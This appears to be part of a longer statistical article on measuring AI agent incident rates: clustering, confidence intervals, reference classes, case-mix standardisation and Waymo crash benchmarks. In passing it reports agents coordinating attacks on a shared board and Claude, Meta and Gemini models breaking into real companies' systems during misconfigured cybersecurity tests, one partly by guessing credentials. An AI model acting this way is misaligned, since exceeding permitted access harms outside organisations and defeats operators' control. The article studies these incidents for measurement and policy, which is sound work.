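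### Why 700 agents are not 700 pieces of evidence

Standard statistical formulas assume that runs are independent, so that the outcome of one says nothing about the outcome of another. Runs that share a faulty task, a network or a message board tend to go wrong together. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and they measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

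Here *m* is the number of runs in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the outcomes are within a cluster. It is 0 if outcomes in the same cluster are no more alike than outcomes in different clusters, and 1 if all runs in a cluster have the same outcome. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would provide the same information.

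Suppose a tester carries out 1,200 runs in 12 batches of 100, with a separate shared environment for each batch and a *ρ* of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 1,200 runs give about as much information as 110 independent runs. If 10% of the runs had incidents, a formula that ignored the batches would give a 95% interval of roughly 8.3% to 11.7%. Accounting for the batches widens the interval to about 4.4% to 15.6%.

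The Hugging Face agents were probably much more alike than that. METR found that participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that an attack could work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. Treating each launch batch as a separate cluster would not solve the problem, because agents launched on 10 and 11 July joined the board that earlier ones had started.

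If all 533 agents already on the board formed a single cluster, even a *ρ* of 0.05 would reduce them to about 19 independent observations, and a *ρ* of 0.5 would reduce them to two. Estimating *ρ* requires comparing clusters, so it can't be done with only one. The breach therefore provides a lot of evidence about how agents behaved on that board, but very little about how often a similar board would lead to an attack elsewhere.

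### How wide the intervals are

Serious incidents are rare, so their counts are small and chance has a large effect on them. If incidents occur independently and the expected number is *μ*, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them:

P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

An exact 95% Poisson interval contains the values of *μ* that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. Its lower limit is the *μ* at which a count of *k* or more has a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the *μ* at which a count of *k* or fewer has a 2.5% chance. Statistical software computes the limits from the chi-squared distribution as ½χ²(0.025; 2*k*) and ½χ²(0.975; 2*k* + 2).

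| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

We divide these limits by exposure to turn them into rates. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs come to 21 per million runs, with an interval from 0.62 ÷ 141,006 to 8.8 ÷ 141,006, or about 4 to 62 per million. Counting the six affected runs instead would give a proportionally much narrower interval of 16 to 93 per million. But four of those runs affected the same company in the same test scenario, so most of the extra precision isn't real.

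Anthropic's later count of four incidents gives an interval of roughly 2 to 21 per billion transcripts. That ninefold range accounts only for chance, not for undetected incidents or the choice of denominator, which made a far bigger difference between Anthropic's two searches.

Small counts make comparisons between agents even less reliable. Suppose two agents have the same exposure, and one has three incidents while the other has six. If their true rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. If one of them had no incidents, the other would need at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

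If an agent has no incidents in *n* independent runs, the one-sided upper 95% bound on its incident rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without an incident is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail, has an upper limit of about 3.7 ÷ *n*.

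AISI found 0 harmful runs in 122 under a strict harm definition. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 122, or about 2.5%, so the runs could not rule out a rate of one harmful run in 50 even if they had been independent. In the earlier example of 12 batches, 1,200 runs without an incident would give an upper bound of about 2.7%, because the effective sample is only 110. Treating those runs as independent would give 0.25%.

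The rule also implies that a strong safety claim requires a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is below one in 47,000, Anthropic's recorded rate in July, a tester would need about 141,000 independent runs without an incident, as many runs as Anthropic searched.

### What reporting laws require

Outsiders need to know the exposure to make these calculations, but the main AI reporting laws concentrate on incidents. California's SB 53, in the text reproduced by CounselStack, lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. None of these measures exposure. The fourth would help separate incidents in internal use from the rest, but calculating a rate for either group would still require knowing how much the models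 were used in that group's setting.

SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Without exposure data, readers will not be able to tell whether a year-to-year rise in incidents reflects more dangerous models or just more use.

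Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes the aims of this duty as early warning, accountability, prompt correction and transparency. An authority can pursue all four aims with individual reports, without calculating a rate.

Santoro expected incident reporting in Europe to begin in August 2026, as did the European Commission when it published its draft guidance. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since entered into force, on 27 July 2026 according to COBALT. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical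 effect before those dates.

The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, and the Office will receive some serious-incident reports. Many agents are such systems, sold by the company that trained the model. As their only supervisor, the Office would be well placed to request usage figures along with the incident reports.

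New York's law also centres on incidents. In July 2025, Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* described the state's bill as requiring reports of certain AI incidents. The bill became the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the legal news site Mondaq. Researchers who design reporting systems have also paid little attention to exposure. Wei and Heim compare such systems along seven dimensions, including who reports, what kind of event they report and whether reporting is mandatory, but none of the seven is the amount of use.

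Santoro considers automated vehicles the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist. He credits mandatory reporting, including the crash reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires, along with vehicle registrations and data transmitted by the cars. The federal crash reports supply the numerator of a crash rate, but the miles have to come from other sources, such as California's annual mileage reports. An equivalent rule for AI agents might require developers to report the number and length of each model's runs every year, and how many had internet access.

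## Which group of runs is an agent to be compared with?

An analyst could use figures like these to calculate several incident rates for the same agent, but would then have to choose one. A single run belongs to many groups at once. It may be a cybersecurity test, a cybersecurity test with an open internet connection, and a cybersecurity test with an open internet connection and no permitted solution. When we apply a group's rate to a particular case, that group is our reference class. The reference-class problem is that each class gives a different rate, and the facts of the case don't determine which class to use.

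The table below shows the problem for one hypothetical agent. All the numbers are invented, and each class lies inside the one above it.

| Reference class | Runs | Runs with an incident | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000,000 | 60 | 0.006% | 0.005% to 0.008% |
| Cybersecurity tests | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 0.07% to 0.13% |
| Cybersecurity tests with open internet | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 2.9% to 5.4% |
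| Such tests with no permitted solution | 100 | 30 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| Such tests whose fictional target shares a real company's name | 4 | 2 | 50% | 7% to 93% |

For another run of the kind in the last row, the table gives risk estimates from 0.006% to 50%, all of which correctly summarize the agent's record. The developer could quote the first row and a critic the fourth, which is 5,000 times higher, and both would be accurate.

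Courts face the same difficulty. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers would take her background risk from women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the defendant would point out that she smokes. A class defined by every known fact about her would contain only her, which is too few people for statistics. An agent's next run is also unique if we describe it in enough detail.

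### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known answer in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". His advice rules out the first row of the table, which is needlessly broad, and probably the last, which has only four runs.

Between those extremes, the answer depends on what "reliable" means. If a rate is reliable when the upper end of its interval is at most twice the lower end, the narrowest acceptable class is the one with 100 runs, and the estimate is 30%. If the interval must instead be at most five percentage points wide, the narrowest acceptable class is the one with 1,000 runs, and the estimate is 4%. Both standards are reasonable, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't include a way to choose between them.

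The rule must also limit which attributes can narrow a class. Suppose 14 of the 100 runs in the fourth row started on a Tuesday, and six of those 14 had incidents, a rate of 43%. "Tuesday runs" is a narrower class, but the day of the week presumably has nothing to do with the risk. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) accepts Reichenbach's rule but adds that we shouldn't split a class by irrelevant attributes. Franklin counts a feature as relevant if it is correlated with the outcome and adds information that other features don't supply. The ideal class then contains the cases that share all the relevant features of the case at hand.

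However, measured correlations can miss relevant features. Franklin notes that two features may matter in combination even if neither matters alone. If an operator had always run its tests without internet access, it would find no correlation between unsolvable tasks and break-ins to outside systems, because no break-ins were possible. It might therefore stop considering whether tasks were solvable, although that feature would matter most if someone left a connection open.

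The ideal class may also be empty. Suppose an operator knows that 4% of its open-internet tests have incidents and that only 0.01% of its runs with strict written limits do, but it has never run an open-internet test with strict limits. What incident rate should it expect if it does? Franklin discusses a puzzle with the same structure, which he regards as unsolved. In it, 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and we have to judge whether a Texan philosopher is one. When the two rates are close, it hardly matters which we use, but when they conflict, any way of combining them is unreliable. The operator can only argue about which feature matters more or run some open-internet tests with strict limits.

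### Can another view of probability avoid the problem?

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem affects everyone who wants probability to guide belief and action, including people who don't share Reichenbach's view that probabilities are frequencies.

On the propensity view, a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. The agent in a cybersecurity test and the agent in a cybersecurity test with open internet are different set-ups with different tendencies, so we still have to choose which group of runs to compare the agent with.

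Another view treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. Its most permissive form avoids the problem, because someone may believe that the risk is 2% or 60% as long as their beliefs are consistent. But this form provides no guidance about what to believe, and Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories". If we add the sensible requirement that beliefs match known frequencies, we have to choose among the five frequencies in the table. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes a similar objection to another philosopher's proposal to read a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief.

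Hájek's own proposal solves part of the problem by treating every probability as conditional, so an agent has a chance of an incident only given certain conditions. The rates in the table are then consistent, since 0.1% is the estimate given a cybersecurity test and 4% is the estimate given a cybersecurity test with open internet. He concedes that this leaves open which conditional probability we should act on, but it does suggest a useful habit of stating the conditions with every rate.

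### Too broad or too small

Choosing a class involves a trade-off between two kinds of error. A rate from a broad class may be precise but wrong for the case at hand, while a rate from a narrow class may be appropriate but badly estimated. The chance error in a rate estimated from *n* independent runs is typically about

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the true rate. Suppose the true rate in open-internet tests with no permitted solution is 30%, and we have seen only four of them. The typical error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 4), or 23 percentage points, which is terrible. But using the 4% from all open-internet tests would put us wrong by 26 points, however many runs lay behind it. So even four relevant runs are a slightly better guide than a thousand less relevant ones.

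The advantage disappears when the classes are more alike. If the true rate in the narrow class were 5%, using the 4% figure would be off by only one percentage point, and we would need about 475 runs in the narrow class before its own record gave a more accurate estimate. The right amount of narrowing therefore depends on how much the true rates differ, which we don't know in advance.

Cheng argues that courts can use data to choose between reference classes, with the same formulas that statisticians use when fitting a curve to scattered points. These formulas weigh fit against complexity. A curve with too many bends follows the random noise and predicts new points badly ("overfitting"), while a straight line may miss a real pattern ("underfitting"). Similarly, an overly narrow reference class overfits and an overly broad one underfits.

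One such formula is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of separate rates we estimate, and *L* is the probability of the observed results if those rates were correct. Lower scores are better. Splitting a class never makes the fit worse, so the 2*k* term adds 2 to the score for each extra rate. The next table shows the scores for the hypothetical agent's 50,000 cybersecurity tests.

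| How we divide the cybersecurity tests | Rates estimated | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | 792.7 |
| Open internet, or not | 2 | 529.8 |
| As above, with open-internet tests split by whether a permitted solution exists | 3 | 428.0 |
| As above, with unsolvable open-internet tests split by Tuesday or another day | 4 | 428.8 |
| As above, split by shared company name instead of by day | 4 | 429.3 |

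The score improves greatly when we separate the open-internet tests, and again when we separate those without a permitted solution. Both four-rate models score worse, so AIC selects the class with 100 runs and a rate of 30%. This improves on Reichenbach's rule because we no longer have to decide how reliable the statistics must be.

But in the last two rows, Tuesday scores slightly better than the shared company name, even though only the shared name could plausibly lead an agent to a real company's website. With only four runs, AIC can't distinguish a real cause from a coincidence. Franklin would bring in prior knowledge here, and would have it tested by experts or in cross-examination. The scores also assume independent runs, so AIC would favour too many splits if the runs came in batches that tended to go wrong together.

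Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the single best model of a phenomenon, but he argues that a court only has to decide which of two parties has proposed the better class. His approach would suit a dispute in which a developer cites its agent's incident rate over all cybersecurity tests and a regulator cites its rate in tests with open internet access. The regulator's class would win easily on the numbers above, but the court would miss a better class that neither side had proposed. Franklin adds that AIC is a respectable choice but has equally credible rivals, some of which judge a model by its smoothness and ignore the number of parameters.

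More recently, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argued in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that making predictions about many cases at once is easier than estimating one individual probability. Suppose one model predicts a 4% risk for a large set of runs and another predicts 30%. Counting the incidents in that set will show that at least one of the models is wrong, and it can then be corrected. A developer with a million recorded runs could do this repeatedly, but it would be little help to a customer about to use an agent once in an unusual setting.

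### The question determines the class

People want incident rates for different purposes, and much of the disagreement about reference classes disappears once we know the purpose.

An operator forecasting its own losses should use runs that resemble the ones it plans. Suppose it plans 1,000 cybersecurity tests with open internet, after checking that every task has a permitted solution. In the hypothetical record, 900 runs fit that description and ten of them had incidents, so the operator would forecast about 11 incidents. It would forecast one if it used the rate for all cybersecurity tests, and 40 if it used the rate for all open-internet tests. The operator does not need to know whether the agent or the environment causes the incidents, as long as neither is about to change.

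Two models can be ranked only if both have run under the same conditions, or if there is a way to adjust for differences in the work they did. Anthropic's first account of its incidents describes three models that broke into real systems in three different scenarios. Only the newest stopped after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison. The warning deserves more weight than the pattern because each scenario included runs by only one of the three models.

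Finding a cause requires comparing two groups of runs that differ only in the suspected cause. The hypothetical agent had incidents in 4% of open-internet tests and in about 0.02% of the other 49,000 cybersecurity tests, a ratio of nearly 200. If all the unsolvable tasks were in the open-internet group, they would explain part of that gap. Comparing only solvable tests gives 1.1% against 0.02%, a ratio of about 54.

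Narrowing a class too far can also hide the cause. Nearly all runs in which an agent has already begun attacking an outside company will count as incidents, whichever model is involved. A class meant to show a system's contribution should therefore use only features settled before the run began, such as its task and permissions.

### Four incidents and one testing firm

Each of these comparisons needs runs without incidents as well as runs with them. Public discussion usually starts from the incidents alone. The summer's breaches all involved Irregular, which built the tests where all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred. Meta and Google have disclosed similar cases, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and the model then broke into another company's systems. In a May test also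 run with Irregular, a Gemini model got into three companies' systems, partly by guessing credentials.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded from Anthropic's four cases that this was "a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures". That may be right, but to establish it we need to know how much of the testing Irregular did, not just that all four incidents involved that firm. If Irregular built a share *s* of all comparable tests, and incidents were independent and equally likely in everyone's tests, the chance that all four would occur in Irregular's tests is *s*⁴.

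| Irregular's share of comparable tests (assumed) | Chance that all four incidents fall there | Lowest plausible incident rate in its tests, relative to other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0016 | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.9 times |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.2 times |

The last column gives a one-sided 95% lower bound. If Irregular built a fifth of the tests, its tests almost certainly had a higher incident rate than the rest. If it built four-fifths, it is unsurprising that all four incidents occurred in its tests, and they could have had a much lower incident rate than the rest.

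The true share isn't public. In its July account, Anthropic calls Irregular "one of" its partners and mentions other cybersecurity benchmarks, including Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitBench, but doesn't break down the 141,006 runs by who built the test.

Even if we knew that the firm had built 20% of the tests, the figure of 0.0016 would overstate the evidence, because the incidents were probably not independent. Anthropic attributes the internet access in all four to a misconfiguration. If a single mistake caused them all, they are closer to one event than four, and the chance of that event happening at a firm with a fifth of the tests is 0.2. Counting the seven affected runs separately would make the error worse, since 0.2⁷ is about one in 78,000. We should also allow for people having noticed the common feature only after the incidents. If five firms had each built a fifth of the tests,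 the chance that all four incidents would occur in the same firm's tests, whichever firm it was, would be 0.008, or five times 0.0016.

The choice of "comparable tests" matters more than any of this. If we counted all 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search as comparable, and 100,000 of them came from Irregular's tests, the chance of finding all four incidents there would be about two in a quadrillion. But we would learn only that cybersecurity tests differ from ordinary work, which we already know. At the other extreme, suppose we counted only cybersecurity tests mistakenly left open to the internet, and Irregular had built all of them. The chance would then be 1, and the four incidents would be no evidence that its tests were riskier in any other way. The concentration of incidents may therefore be evidence of why connections were open, but not of how agents behave once they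 are.

Anthropic has released a little evidence about runs in which nothing serious happened. While monitoring its own recent tests, it found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of. None of these cases compromised outside systems, which suggests that a misconfiguration alone is not enough to cause a breach. But Anthropic doesn't say how many runs were affected or show that the faults were as serious as an open internet connection, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with Irregular's.

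The cases at Meta and Google make a fault at Irregular more plausible because they involved different developers, but they don't add much to the calculation. We don't know what share of either company's tests involved Irregular, and after Anthropic's disclosure in July, any other client had an obvious reason to check those tests first. Agents have also overstepped in tests that didn't involve Irregular, including OpenAI's ExploitGym runs and AISI's challenge.

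### "Permissions, not models"

The same reasoning applies to broader claims, such as "most agent incidents are caused by permissions, not models". A review of 100 incidents might find that the agent had broad permissions in 80 of them. How well this supports the claim depends on how common broad permissions are among all runs.

| Share of all runs with broad permissions (assumed) | Incident rate with broad permissions ÷ rate with narrow ones |
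|---|---|
| 20% | 16 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.2 |

In the first case, agents with broad permissions have many more incidents per run than other agents. In the second, they have the same rate, and in the third they have a lower one, perhaps because operators grant broad permissions only to systems they trust. The 100 incident reports would look the same in all three cases.

One feature shared by Anthropic's four incidents is uninformative for this reason. In each, the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that accompany released models. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity tests, so nearly all the uneventful runs must have lacked those safeguards too. The safeguards might still have prevented the breaches, but we would need runs with them on to find out. It is also uninformative that all four incidents involved Claude, since Anthropic was searching its own records.

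Anthropic says cybersecurity tests are "unusually likely" to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and because developers run them many thousands of times. Rewarding persistence would raise the rate of incidents per run, but running the tests more often raises only the number of incidents.

The "not models" half of the claim needs separate evidence, from different models working with the same permissions. The claim also assumes that each incident has one cause. If a breach requires both an open connection and a reckless model, it makes no sense to ask which of the two causes "most" breaches. Tom's Guide recommends giving agents fewer permissions because this limits the damage from an unexpected decision, and that is true regardless of how much each cause contributes.

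An operator could test the claim without fully analyzing every uneventful run, by drawing runs at random and recording the model, permissions and type of task in each. Epidemiologists studying a rare disease often do something similar in case-control studies, which compare patients with a sample of people who don't have the disease. A random sample of 400 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would be enough to estimate Irregular's share to within about five percentage points.

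## How can rates be adjusted for different tasks and settings?

Once we know the task and permissions in each run, we can compare two agents on similar work even if one did much more risky work overall. In a hypothetical example, agents A and B each complete 10,000 runs. Some runs are read-only, meaning the agent can look at files but not change them, and in the rest it has write access.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
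|---|---|---|
| Read-only runs | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents in read-only runs | 18 (0.2%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Runs with write access | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Incidents in runs with write access | 40 (4%) | 240 (3%) |
| All incidents | 58 (0.58%) | 242 (2.42%) |

B's overall rate is about four times A's, but B has the lower rate in both kinds of work. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because write access is much riskier for both agents, and B had it in 80% of its runs while A had it in only 10%. B's operator still had to deal with 242 incidents, so the overall rate is useful for counting losses, but it is a poor guide for choosing an agent for a given job.

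### Giving both agents the same case mix

Direct standardisation recalculates each agent's rate as if both had done the same mix of work:

standardised rate = sum, over all kinds of work, of standard share × the agent's own rate

If half of the runs were read-only and half had write access, A's rate would be 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.1%, and B's would be 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.55%. With A's actual mix, the rates would be 0.58% for A and 0.39% for B, and with B's actual mix, they would be 3.24% for A and 2.42% for B. B has the lower overall rate with any mix because its rate is lower in both kinds of work. If each agent had the lower rate in one kind of work, the ranking would depend on the mix, and a buyer should use the mix of its own planned work.

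Standardising also makes the result less certain. At the 50/50 mix, A's rate exceeds B's by 0.55 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 1.19 if the runs are independent. Most of that uncertainty comes from A's 1,000 runs with write access, which make up a tenth of its record but get half the weight. The numbers are therefore strong evidence that B isn't four times worse, but only weak evidence that B is safer.

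Indirect standardisation needs less data than direct standardisation. The analyst takes the rate for each kind of work from a reference group, calculates how many incidents an agent with those rates would have had on the same work, and divides the observed number by this expected number. Analysts often compare hospitals this way, using the standardised mortality ratio, which *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* examines.

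If the reference group is A and B combined, its rates are 20 in 11,000 (0.18%) for read-only runs and 280 in 9,000 (3.11%) for runs with write access. At those rates, A's expected count is 47.5 incidents and its actual count is 58, a ratio of 1.22. B's expected count is 252.5 and its actual count is 242, a ratio of 0.96. The calculation doesn't use an agent's own rate for each kind of work, so it still works when an agent has too few runs of some kind to estimate that rate.

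The ratios of two systems are not strictly comparable, however, because each is weighted by that system's own case mix. Suppose the reference rates are 0.2% for read-only runs and 3% for runs with write access, and two operators use the same agent, whose rates are 0.6% and 3%. The first operator gives it 9,000 read-only runs and 1,000 with write access, so it has 84 incidents against an expected 48, a ratio of 1.75. The second gives it 2,000 read-only runs and 8,000 with write access, so it has 252 incidents against an expected 244, a ratio of 1.03. Each ratio correctly compares the agent with the reference group on that operator's work, but the two ratios differ only because the operators gave the agent different mixes of runs. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, using Dutch hospital discharges from 2003 to 2009.

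### How much of the gap comes from the work?

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two overall rates into a part due to case mix and a part due to the rates within each group:

difference = sum of (difference in share × average rate) + sum of (difference in rate × average share)

B's overall rate is 1.84 percentage points higher than A's. The table splits this gap, with all results in percentage points.

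| | Read-only | Write access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | (0.2 − 0.9) × 0.15 = −0.105 | (0.8 − 0.1) × 3.5 = +2.45 | +2.345 |
| Rates within each kind of work | (0.1 − 0.2) × 0.55 = −0.055 | (3 − 4) × 0.45 = −0.45 | −0.505 |

The case mix alone would put B 2.345 points above A, but B's lower rates reduce that gap by 0.505 points. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of factors and populations. It also distinguishes explaining a gap between populations from predicting individual outcomes with regression. Write access might predict incidents in single runs very well, but it would explain none of the gap between two agents that had it equally often.

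The −0.505 includes the effects of every difference between A's and B's runs other than their shares of write access. Some of those differences may belong to the environment, so the figure may not measure the effect of the system alone.

### Where adjustment fails

Adjustment can't account for risk factors that nobody recorded. Suppose both agents had incidents in 5% of write-access runs on live systems and 1% of those on test copies, but the log didn't record which kind of system each run used. If three-quarters of A's write-access runs and half of B's were on live systems, A's rate would be 4% and B's 3%, as in the example. The agents would be equally safe with write access, and B's rate would be lower only because fewer of its runs were on live systems.

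Direct standardisation also fails when the systems' work doesn't overlap. If A had never had write access, it would have no rate for runs with write access to enter in the formula. More detailed records make such gaps more common, because they divide the runs into more groups. *Direct risk standardisation* applied the conventional method to 146 English hospitals and found that each lacked patients with some combinations of risk factors. The weights should add up to 1, but in many hospitals the weights for the remaining combinations added up to less than 0.8.

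The paper's alternative standardises by patients' predicted risk instead of by exact combinations of risk factors. Two of the eight hospitals with the worst mortality under the conventional method were not among the worst 40 under the new one. A similar approach could estimate A's rate for work it had never done, but the estimate would depend entirely on the model that predicted risk.

A third problem is that operators can use the same label differently. Suppose operators X and Y use the same agent for identical work. Each has 6,000 harmless runs with a 0.1% incident rate, 3,000 moderately risky runs with a 1% rate, and 1,000 dangerous runs with a 5% rate, so each has 86 incidents. X labels both the moderate and the dangerous runs "high-risk", while Y uses that label only for the dangerous ones. An analyst who sees only the labels adjusts for them using the two operators' combined rates.

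| | Operator X | Operator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Runs labelled high-risk | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Observed incidents | 86 | 86 |
| Expected incidents | 121 | 51 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.71 | 1.68 |

The raw rates were equal, as they should have been, but the adjustment made Y look 2.4 times as dangerous as X. Hospital researchers call this mistake the constant risk fallacy, the assumption that a risk factor is related to the outcome in the same way everywhere. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* cites a British case in which the effects of patients' other illnesses and type of admission varied considerably between hospitals. Differences in record-keeping and admission practices could explain this without any difference in the quality of care. The paper also warns against a "case-mix adjustment fallacy", crediting or blaming the hospital for whatever variation remains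 after adjustment.

Finally, an analyst can mistakenly adjust away a difference that comes from the agents' own behaviour. Suppose agents C and D each begin 10,000 runs with read-only access, and both have incidents in 0.1% of runs that stay read-only and 5% of runs in which they obtain write access. C obtains it in 1% of its runs and D in 20%, so C has about 15 incidents and D has 108. If we standardise by the access each agent held at the end of the run, the two agents have the same adjusted rate, even though D has about seven times as many incidents because it obtains write access more often. Adjusting for the access that the operator granted at the start would preserve this difference, because both agents started with the same permissions.

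### Waymo's crash rates

Automated vehicles are a good example of how far adjustment can go, since at least one large company, the driverless-taxi operator Waymo, publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has also published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.1 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the same team, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest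 reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo now uses the same methods for a public data page, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
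| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals in the last column come from applying the Poisson method to the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (about 183, 80 and 3) and treating the human benchmark as exact. The method assumes that incidents are independent, which is much more plausible for crashes on different streets and days than for agents that share a message board. The intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark.

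Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically useful comparison of fatal crashes alone. Its totals also combine many versions of its software and hardware, and recent versions count most because mileage has grown so quickly.

### Matching the roads, the places and the times

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of roads that Waymo's figures cover, which leaves out freeways. Crash rates also vary within a county and tend to be higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human rate in each small area by its own mileage there:

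expected crashes = sum, over all areas, of Waymo's miles × human crashes per mile

This is indirect standardisation with human drivers as the reference group, and the published reduction is 1 − observed ÷ expected. It is a sensible way to estimate what would have happened if average human drivers had driven Waymo's miles, but the reductions aren't suitable for ranking cities or companies. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, although its own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmarks are much further apart, at 6.71 and 2.49, so even if Waymo had matched its San Francisco rate in Los Angeles, the reduction there would have been only 73%.

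San Francisco also strongly influences the headline figure, because it accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts.

Waymo could not adjust the human benchmark for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark understates the human crash rate for comparable driving and Waymo's real advantage is larger, while if they do a smaller share, the advantage is smaller.

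The unit of counting has to match too. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous. A related mismatch affects the rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles that Abraham and colleagues calculated from the AI Incident Database. Their incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses, while their miles came only from California, so they advise caution in comparing the rate with human crash rates.

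### Crashes that nobody reports

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, but companies like Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal government. Waymo therefore corrects its benchmark for human drivers' injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of them are never reported to police. If the correction divides reported crashes by 0.68, it raises the benchmark by nearly half, and without it Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

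The correction for under-reporting is a national average, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct for under-reporting of crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. Humans probably under-report those crashes more than Waymo does, so leaving them uncorrected likely understates Waymo's advantage.

Many of these decisions follow the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a set of fifteen recommendations by researchers from universities, insurers and industry. The recommendations include reconciling differences in crash reporting and stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to 1,000,000 cuts it by a quarter, even though both are gains of 250,000 miles. The checklist's lead author, John Scanlon, works at Waymo,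 so a study that follows it still needs an outside check.

### An independent comparison

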